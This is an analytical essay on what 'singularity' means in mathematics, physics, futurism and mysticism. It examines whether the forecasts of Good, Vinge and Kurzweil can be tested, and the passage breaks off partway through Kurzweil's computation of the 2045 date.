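# The word "singularity" in futurism and in mysticism: whether the senses match, and whether forecasts that use the word can be tested

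## The word in mathematics and physics, and what makes a forecast testable

Writers on two very different subjects have borrowed the term "singularity" from mathematics and physics. Futurists, who write about the long-run course of technology, use it for a break in human history that they expect technology to cause. Some mystics and religious thinkers use it, or words translated as "singularity", for union with God, for the soul's singleness, or for an end toward which history converges. Do futurists and mystics mean the same thing by the word, and could anything show either of them wrong?

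Whether the senses match depends on which futurist and which mystic are being compared. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge meant a point past which humans cannot predict, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil means a date that he extrapolates from exponential curves. A contemplative who speaks of mystical union, the experience or state of oneness with God or ultimate reality, may be describing something that happened to one person. The futurists took the word from the sciences, so the scientific meanings come first.

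### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or badly behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Mathematicians can also call a point singular when the function stays finite there. For example, the absolute value function, which makes negative numbers positive, has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. In both cases the singularity is a property of the formula, and whatever the formula describes may or may not behave strangely at that point.

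Futurists usually have growth over time in mind, and two similar equations for growth behave very differently. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. It follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity, t is time and k is the rate. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting amount, and it gives a finite number for any date. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year (k = 0.02) doubles about every 35 years, reaches 2.72 after 50 years and roughly 22,000 after 500, and is still finite after a million years.

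In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where x goes to infinity. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. With the same numbers as before, a starting size x0 of 1 and k = 0.02, it falls in year 50.

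| Year | Exponential, dx/dt = 0.02x | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = 0.02x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.71 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. Because each interval is half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

After ten years the two curves differ by only about 2 percent, so a historian with rough data for the early stretch could not tell them apart. The date is also sensitive to k. If the true k is 0.018 instead of 0.02, the singularity moves from year 50 to after year 55. Growth that is only slightly more than proportional to size still produces a singularity. For example, dx/dt = 0.02x^1.1 reaches infinity in year 500. After its singularity, the hyperbolic formula gives impossible negative values (−50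 in year 51). Since no population or output on a finite planet can become infinite, the formula must stop fitting some time before that date, and it can't be used to predict what happens instead.

Writers on technology often confuse the two kinds of growth. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the term to a point where "exponential technological progress approaches something resembling a vertical limit", but an exponential curve has no vertical limit. They also describe an early case of the same problem. The historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and by 1909 he was predicting that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and a forecaster has to show that it does.

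### The centre of a black hole and its edge

Physicists use the word for a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in another of its basic structures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). When the geometry breaks down, many treat the singularity as an end or "edge" of spacetime, though making this idea precise raises numerous difficulties. General relativity, the current theory of spacetime, implies that such breakdowns must occur in some real situations.

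An event horizon is a boundary, distinct from a singularity, from behind which no signal can return. For a simple, non-rotating black hole, the open textbook library LibreTexts puts it at the radius r = 2m, where m is the mass expressed as a length. For the mass of the Sun, this is about three kilometres. Inside that radius, every path open to light or matter leads further in, so nothing that happens there can affect anything outside. LibreTexts adds that horizons can also occur without a black hole.

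The usual coordinates for a black hole have probably encouraged the confusion. In these coordinates the formula contains the term 1/(1 − 2m/r), which goes to infinity at the horizon, r = 2m, so the formula has a mathematical singularity there. A better choice of coordinates removes this singularity, but no choice removes the breakdown at r = 0. A traveller falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special.

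Futurists regularly conflate a black hole's centre with its event horizon. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, a cultural history of the idea, Krüger (2021) notes that Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole in 1983 and to the event horizon in 1993. The article opens with a glossary entry from the Extropians, a Californian movement of the late 1980s that wanted to overcome human limits with technology. The entry describes the Singularity as a black hole so strong that "no light can be shed on what lies beyond it".

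The two comparisons support different claims about history. The singularity comparison implies that a previously successful theory stops working. Under the horizon comparison, the theory may hold on both sides, but observers outside receive no information from inside. Observers who cross the horizon can see what is there, whereas a theory's breakdown does not depend on the observer's position. The horizon better fits what futurists call a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which people today supposedly cannot foresee events. The comparison is still loose, because nobody at any date receives signals from the future.

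### The remark that Ulam reported

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, who had worked on computing, game theory and nuclear weapons. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that the human race seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

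Futurists have relied heavily on that one sentence, but it is weak evidence of von Neumann's own wording. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark just before it, about how the interests of humanity may change, but not around this one. The sentence summarizes a conversation, which Ulam did not date, and the reader cannot tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The letters and draft of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent the text to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on December 30, 1957, describing it as written "in haste" and open to changes. Before it was printed, he revised several nearby phrases, changing "divination" to "intuition", for instance, but left the singularity sentence as it was.

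"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of functions of complex numbers, for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The function e^(1/x) partly illustrates this at zero, because it grows to infinity as x approaches from the right and falls to zero as x approaches from the left. Ulam and von Neumann, both mathematicians, would have known the term well. If they meant it strictly, the remark was about history becoming wild and patternless, not growing to infinity. A page later Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", another technical term, for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Singularities block such an extension, which makes the strict reading attractive. But "essential" may just as well have meant "fundamental", and the one sentence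 is too little evidence to decide between the two readings.

The remark also specifies no cause beyond accelerating technology, no threshold, and nobody affected except "the race". "Could not continue" could mean extinction or a change of habits as large as the one that followed farming. The sentence in the obituary doesn't mention superhuman machines. Vinge (1993) acknowledged this in *The coming technological singularity*. He thought that von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

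Von Neumann's own published views support the same reading. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) warned that technology was outgrowing the Earth. He argued that human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly let people do things on a larger scale in the same time, and the units of politics, war and trade had grown accordingly. That growth had worked as a safety valve since the eighteenth century. Now the units were approaching the size of the planet and the valve was closing, as nuclear weapons had made plain. He concludes in a later passage, which the forum post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, that widening the area of operations can no longer absorb further acceleration. In this argument, acceleration runs into a limit of fixed size, and nothing goes to infinity. Von Neumann wrote that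 "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that most people now attach to the word came from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument itself is short, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of it, quotes all but Good's closing proviso before taking it apart. In steps:

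1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on in a chain, leaving human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it is docile enough to explain how they can control it (this is the proviso).

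Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not use the word "singularity", and *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, describes the concept as one "later known as" the technological singularity. Good did use religious language when he predicted that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", but this was a joke that reverses the creation story, and it is weak evidence that his idea is related to a mystic's.

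Chalmers points out that the steps depend on there being such a thing as intelligence and on being able to compare it between systems. Inferring what will happen from what a machine could do also requires that each machine in turn does what it is capable of. Disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could each stop that from happening.

Step 4 also has a gap, between "better" and "far behind". Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, with each gain half the last. The machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. If every generation instead gains 10 percent and takes equally long, capability grows exponentially and without limit, but does not become infinite at any finite date. Chalmers considers a faster case, in which each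 machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and twice as fast. The first design cycle takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit within four years. This is a finite-time singularity of the same kind as in dx/dt = kx². Chalmers adds that physics rules out reaching infinity, but he argues that it leaves room for machines far beyond human level. Good's words fit all three growth patterns, unless "explosion" excludes the one that levels off, and he gave no reason for excluding it beyond the chain itself.

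### Ambiguity, vagueness and the parts of a forecast

Two kinds of imprecision have already come up, ambiguity and vagueness, and they need different fixes. An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings. "She is waiting by the bank" may put her beside a river or beside a branch that lends money, and asking the speaker which kind of bank was meant settles it. A vague expression has one meaning with no sharp boundary. As soup cools, "The soup is hot" doesn't become false at any particular degree. Asking the speaker what she meant won't supply a cutoff, so someone has to set one.

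"Singularity" is ambiguous. It can mean an infinite value in a formula, a breakdown of spacetime, a prediction horizon or a chain of self-designing machines. Several of these meanings are also vague. For example, Ulam's sentence concerns the end of "human affairs, as we know them", but a reader can't tell from that how much change would count.

A forecast that anyone can test needs an event, a threshold that settles whether the event has occurred, a date by which it must occur, and a judge. In the forecast "The next national census will put this town's population above 50,000", the event is growth, the threshold is 50,000, the census fixes the date, and the statistics office is the judge. Forecasters call such rules resolution criteria when they set them in advance. The judge matters because somebody must decide the borderline cases, and a forecaster who decides them himself after the fact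 is tempted to be lenient.

Good's paper contains a forecast that comes fairly close to being testable. In a sentence reproduced by organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He specified an event and a date, and the definition in step 1 serves as a demanding threshold. He named no judge, but none was needed, because the century ended without any machine near that threshold and the forecast failed. It is less clear how much the failure counts against Good, because someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance, for example, expects it not to happen four times in ten. His further prediction, that the explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", has no threshold.

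Adams gave a date, 2025, but no measure of progress for checking the line to infinity. Von Neumann was in one respect easier to prove wrong than either. Ulam reports that von Neumann's political forecasts before and during the Second World War were mostly right, but that after the war he thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely, and it did not happen. Even a rough forecast can be clearly wrong when the expected event is large and the time is short.

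A forecast's escape clauses deserve as much scrutiny as its date. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive "before too long, absent defeaters", and he defines both phrases. "Before long" means within centuries, with a further margin for the later stages. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it is close to trivial. Under these definitions the claim can fail in principle, but not within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

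A growth formula that reaches infinity at a singular date can be tested against the values it predicts before that date, although nobody can observe the infinite value itself. In the example above, the hyperbolic formula predicts a level of 5 in year 40 and 50 in year 49, so an analyst who finds 2.2 in year 40 can reject it ten years before the singular date. The growth equations that researchers have fitted to population and economic records can be checked in the same way.

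Some uses of "singularity" are not forecasts, so they do not need a date. A person who reports an experience of union with God is making a claim about something in the past. Others may doubt the report, or accept the experience and reject the theology, but it makes no sense to ask when it will happen. It is fair to ask that of a religious writer who says that history is converging on an end.

### What would make two uses one idea

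Whether futurists and mystics have the same idea of a "singularity" depends on the standard of sameness. The strictest standard is that both uses of the word refer to the same thing. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" describe a light in different parts of the sky at different hours, but astronomers found that both are the planet Venus. By this standard, the technological and mystical singularities would be one idea only if both uses referred to a single event or state, whatever futurists and mystics believed about it.

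Under a different standard, two uses of a word match if they share a description, even when they refer to different things. "The mayor" means the same in Lyon and in Leeds but refers to two different people. Similarly, a futurist and a contemplative might both define their singularity as a state that ordinary human understanding cannot reach, while one is talking about the world's machines and the other about a soul at prayer. The definition has to be one that each would actually give, because a critic can make almost any two things match by describing both vaguely enough.

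The weakest standard for a match is that the two uses share some features. Both may involve a threshold, an irreversible change, or difficulty describing what lies beyond. Such overlap is easy to find and proves little by itself. Outsiders can't see into a sealed letter or a black hole, for example, but that doesn't make them the same kind of thing. Shared features can still be worth collecting because they may show that one writer borrowed from another or that both had the same hope, but that is a finding about the people who use the word, not about its meaning.

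The standard used to match the two senses determines whether evidence about one bears on the other. If both uses of the word refer to one event, whatever confirms or refutes the futurist's account of it also bears directly on the mystic's. If they share only a description or some features, a missed date counts against the futurist's forecast but not the mystic's claims, and a monk's experience of oneness is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

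## Vernor Vinge: the point past which humans cannot predict

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had reasoned that once a machine matched human intelligence, people would soon stop being the source of new ideas, so whatever came next would be "in some sense unknowable". The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes the interview and the earliest printed use the dictionary's contributors have found, from Vinge's January 1983 column in the magazine Omni.

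### A magazine column and a novel

In the column, Vinge predicted that people would "soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". According to Krüger's history, Vinge changed the comparison in 1993 from the centre of a black hole to its event horizon, but neither printed version of Vinge's 1993 paper mentions a black hole.

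Vinge's evidence in 1983 came from science fiction, which he wrote himself. He thought the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, a writer who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to include an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress. What novelists found plausible is weak evidence about what engineers will build.

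In Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a few people come out of suspended animation after fifty million years and find no other humans on Earth. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a thesis on the idea in and outside fiction, quotes one character's explanation. The character says that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, and that by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but the survivors could not have understood them. The character calls this a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and adds that the new models are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

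The survivors live long after the event and still can't say what it was. We can learn the outcome of an ordinary future event, such as an election, by waiting. In the novel the obstacle is the survivors' limited intelligence, which time does not remove. Other characters suspect ecological collapse, nuclear war or aliens, and a planet without people fits those theories as well as it fits a departure to some higher state. Vinge keeps the event offstage. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, this is one of several devices that novelists use when their subject is incomprehensible by definition.

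Vinge's own forecast differed from the date in the novel. In a 1985 afterword, he predicted that the real event would happen within his readers' lifetimes, according to Stewart Brand (1999), writing for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

### The argument of the 1993 paper

Vinge made the full case at a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993, and the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), contain his paper. He describes four ways in which technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence:

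- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them will work. How much confidence it justifies depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. If all four depend on the same thing, the chance may be no better than 20 percent. Vinge says that the first three depend on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the paper with notes from 2003,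 adds that the fourth does too, indirectly. The chance in this example therefore lies somewhere between 20 and 59 percent.

Vinge then argues that progress will be much faster when minds greater than ours drive it, and that it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge adds an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. He thinks a machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

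The analogy supports a large jump in speed, but it does not show that the jumps will continue. Humans gained an enormous advantage over other animals without redesigning their own brains every few years. Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway" but gives no growth equation, so the paper contains no finite-time singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics for a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

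### A cause and a limit on knowledge

In the 1993 paper, Vinge predicts that technology will create minds greater than ours, which will take over progress, and says that people cannot foresee what will happen after that. He again cites the science-fiction writers to describe this limit, saying they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". The creation of greater minds is the more basic idea, since he considers superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and without it expects only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

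The future could become unpredictable to humans without superhuman minds being the cause. In the 2001 interview, Vinge read von Neumann's remark that way, and others soon used Vinge's word in the same sense. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. The quoted definition does not mention superhuman minds. According to the SF Encyclopedia, some even argue that a version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier cultures could not have predicted a life lived through the internet and mobile phones. Many other periods in history would also count as singularities if they only had to be unpredictable to earlier generations.

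Vinge's own distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind shows that greater-than-human intelligence could arrive without making the future unpredictable to humans. He calls a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, and he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight. Given enough time, people could in principle follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind, because a person could have taken each step. Only strong superhumanity gives much support to the claim that humans cannot predict what comes afterward. Yet Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and his date for its arrival, cover any kind.

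Even for strong superhumanity, the argument also requires that people can't predict what a greater mind will do, and this is only partly true. A dog doesn't know why its owner goes to work, but it may predict quite well when she will be home. Similarly, people might foresee some results of a superhuman mind's activity without understanding how it produced them, especially if they knew its aims.

Vinge described the limit more strictly at some times than at others. In September 2005 he called what lies beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which leaves room for partial knowledge. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) said that events beyond the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Planning for the period afterwards is pointless if the flatworm comparison is right,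 but only harder than usual if the future is just less predictable.

### The range from 2005 to 2030

Vinge states the paper's forecast in several ways. In the abstract, he predicts "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and the end of the human era "shortly after". In the main text, he expects greater-than-human intelligence to actually be created within thirty years, "based largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He then notes the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from shifting, he says that he will be surprised if the event occurs before 2005 or after 2030.

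| Claim in the 1993 paper | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | March 2023 | Unsettled, because the means can exist before anyone uses them |
| Greater-than-human intelligence will exist | March 2023 | Missed, on a demanding definition |
| It will not arrive before 2005 | End of 2004 | Correct, on the same definition |
| It will arrive by 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
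| The human era will end "shortly after" | None | Impossible to judge without a date |

In his 2007 talk, Vinge gave the demanding definition, creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no machine met it in March 2023. His 1993 paper allows a much easier test, because he writes there that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. If such a pair counts as a superhumanly intelligent user, which the third route arguably allows, the event had already happened when he predicted it. Vinge doesn't say in the paper which reading applies, so a lenient judge and a strict one could date the event decades apart.

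Vinge deserves only a little credit for getting the lower limit right, because anyone who thought superhuman machines impossible would also have predicted that none would appear before 2005. The upper limit, 2030, is more informative because Vinge and the sceptics disagree about it. At the end of 2026, four years remain, and a few prominent people have already announced that the singularity has begun.

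If 2030 passes without the event, it will also be unclear how much that counts against Vinge's judgment, because "surprised" doesn't specify a probability. A miss would count heavily if he meant a one in twenty chance of a later arrival, but much less if he meant one in four.

The range also leaves unclear which part of the change must fall inside it. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Two years later he described a soft takeoff as taking "years" and added that people might dispute exactly when it began and ended. A century-long transition that began in 2029 would fit the range if the forecast refers to the first superhuman mind, but not if it refers to the end of the human era.

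Vinge did not change his deadline. He called the range reasonable in 2003, and Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes him saying he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030". Vinge (2010) repeated the schedule in the notes for a talk to an AI conference. He died in March 2024, with more than six years of the range remaining.

But he weakened the claim attached to the date. From 2005 onwards he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and in September of that year he said that it was "not at all a sure thing". The most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability well below one half, and the new wording also excludes futures in which war or another disaster comes first. He changed his advice on method too. He had largely based his date on extrapolating a hardware trend, but Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05,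 April 2005*, told an audience of computer specialists not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios instead.

### Signs of its approach and signs of failure

Because the singularity might be decades away, Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as it came closer. A symptom is evidence of a coming singularity only if it is more likely when one is coming than when one is not. Suppose an observer gives the singularity a 20 percent chance, then sees a symptom that had a 95 percent chance of appearing if a singularity were coming and an 80 percent chance under ordinary progress. Her estimate should rise only to about 23 percent. If the symptom had only a 10 percent chance under ordinary progress, her estimate should rise to about 70 percent.

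The symptom with the largest consequences is that automation will replace "higher and higher level jobs", until only a small elite does truly productive work and long-predicted technological unemployment arrives. Ordinary progress could cause much of this. Vinge's examples from 1993 are programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which took over skilled work without becoming superhuman at anything else. Cheap machines somewhat below human level could also cause mass unemployment. The symptom would better distinguish a runaway from ordinary progress if it concerned one job, designing better AI systems, because the runaway depends on machines doing that job. Testing for it would then require a measure of how much of that work machines do without people.

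A second symptom, the faster spread of ideas, is even less useful for telling the two futures apart, because cheaper communication should speed the spread of ideas in either one, without any increase in intelligence. Vinge wrote that his early ideas had taken decades to reach the general culture and that the delay now seemed "more like eighteen months", though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine Whole Earth Review, leaves out the eighteen-month figure and keeps only the general claim.

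Vinge also expected other artists to face the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any visible effect, a problem that good computer graphics are enough to cause.

A hard takeoff would make all these symptoms less useful. In the 1993 paper, Vinge thought that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, and in 2005 he described a hard takeoff as one "without obvious precursors". In a 2008 essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he imagined an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. A complete absence of symptoms would therefore count against a soft takeoff, which should be visible as it approaches, but not against a hard one.

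To his credit, Vinge also said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. He might be wrong because minds depend on something that computers lack, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued in different ways, or because single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In either case, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. There would be very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

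The predicted date depends heavily on how much computing a neuron does. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. The paper also reports a conjecture from another minority that implied a gap of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to close, which puts equal hardware in 2012, and a factor of ten billion takes about 66 years, which puts it in 2058.

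Hardware did not level off on that schedule. In 2010 Vinge noted that the fastest machines had reached petaflops speeds, at least a quadrillion arithmetical operations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection. This removes one sign of failure, but ordinary progress would also produce better chips. The sign is also only weakly linked to the theory. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, but a program without understanding might still design excellent chips, so hardware could have kept improving even if he was right. It could also have stopped improving for physical reasons after becoming powerful enough for a superhuman mind.

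In his 2003 notes, Vinge said he had left out the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that engineers might have all the computing power they needed but be unable to organise it with software. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do. If one doubling adds one unit, hardware a thousand times better adds about ten units, and hardware a million times better adds about twenty. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore produce only linear growth in useful results.

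He proposed watching progress with large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. The 2007 talk also describes what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. Software projects would collapse so badly that their owners abandoned them, demand for faster chips would fall because nobody could use them properly, and manufacturers would slow chip development even though physics still allowed improvement. He imagines old nerds in 2040 wondering where the singularity is.

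These are better tests than the hardware curve because they concern the step that Vinge considered most doubtful. The second trend has since supported his forecast. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain. Engineers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and the results keep improving with more computing power. That is evidence against the strictest form of the half-joking law, but it does not show that AI will surpass human ability in every field or that a runaway will follow.

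### Claims about the far side of the wall

If nothing can be known in advance about what follows the singularity, nobody can check a claim about it in advance. A promise of immortality and a warning of extinction would be equally unsupported. Vinge nevertheless made many such claims in the 1993 paper. He said his best guesses came from thinking about strong superhumanity, which was supposed to make guessing impossible. He thought human extinction was possible, and he imagined minds of about human level doing narrow jobs inside larger ones. He also expected strongly superhuman beings to copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast connections.

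In the April 2005 talk, Vinge compared speculation about the period after the singularity to a tadpole's views on "wetlands management", and said that it goes "beyond futurology into fantasy". In notes from 2010, he said that people had learned no more about that period since 1993, though he thought they might have learned more about the run-up to it. But in the same notes he argued that whatever life came afterwards should welcome ordinary humans, because they would be a useful backup in a disaster. This is a claim about the period after the singularity, and it is reassuring only if we can predict how superhuman minds will weigh their interests.

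If observers agreed on a threshold, they could check whether superhuman intelligence had arrived. They could test a single machine against people, field by field. They would have much more trouble with a network that "wakes up", since Vinge gives no test for whether a network is awake. People could also test his claim that humans cannot predict what happens past this point, though only afterwards. They could write down detailed predictions now and see how many came true once superhuman minds existed. If many did, the claim was wrong. Someone who can understand the outcome would have to survive to make this check, and the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* could not understand it.

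Vinge ended the 1993 paper by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". By that definition, any mind too great for humans to understand would count as God, including a machine that took no interest in people. Vinge had also written that the new era could look like a place without end where "we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries". That is closer to what contemplatives describe, but he said that from another angle the same outcome resembled his worst case.

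Journalists and friends often asked Vinge whether the singularity was a religious apocalypse in disguise, a "Rapture of the Nerds". In 2010 he replied that one of his newer routes to the singularity, in which networked sensors and processors fill the physical world, was more like animism, the belief that spirits inhabit ordinary things. He concluded that religious analogies lay "in all directions", because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about mind. If each route resembles a different religion, the singularity's resemblance to any one religion is weak evidence that they share a common idea.

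## Ray Kurzweil: a date read off exponential curves

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built a reading machine for blind people and worked on speech recognition, published the best-known trend extrapolation in 2005, the same year Vinge told an audience not to accept one. Kurzweil's book dates the singularity to 2045. He also gives 2029 as the date for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, and he has bet money on that prediction.

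### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the theory behind both dates. In steps:

1. Evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the methods from one stage to create the next.
2. Because of this feedback, the speed, cost-effectiveness and overall power of the process grow exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises.
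4. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off.
5. A new method takes over when the old one is exhausted, and the overall growth continues.

His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive methods, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

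Kurzweil also gives a simple model in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To include step 3, he multiplies the right-hand side by spending, which he assumes also grows exponentially, at rate c. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, and its solution is W = W0·exp((k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)). This is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially, but it is still finite at every date. The solution printed in the essay has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly, though the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.

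Step 3 describes a stronger feedback than the equation contains. It is worded as if people spend more because computers have improved, but in the equation spending rises over time whether or not computers improve. If Kurzweil had instead made spending proportional to W, the equation would be dW/dt = kW², and W would reach infinity at a definite date.

The law is easier to test for some quantities than for others. Anyone can look up what a computer cost and how fast it ran. But Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Overall progress has no unit of measurement, so any count of those years would depend on the method the analyst chose.

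Kurzweil accepts that nobody can predict which company or design will succeed, but argues that the combined result is predictable. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he compares this to a gas: physicists can calculate its pressure although they cannot follow a single molecule. The comparison is only partly fair. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, which do not react to published forecasts, whereas far fewer companies make advanced chips, they watch the same trends, and one war or recession can affect all of them.

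### From the price of computing to 2045

The date also depends on an estimate of the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page from a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book:

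- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. A year's spending will therefore buy 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's spending will buy 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

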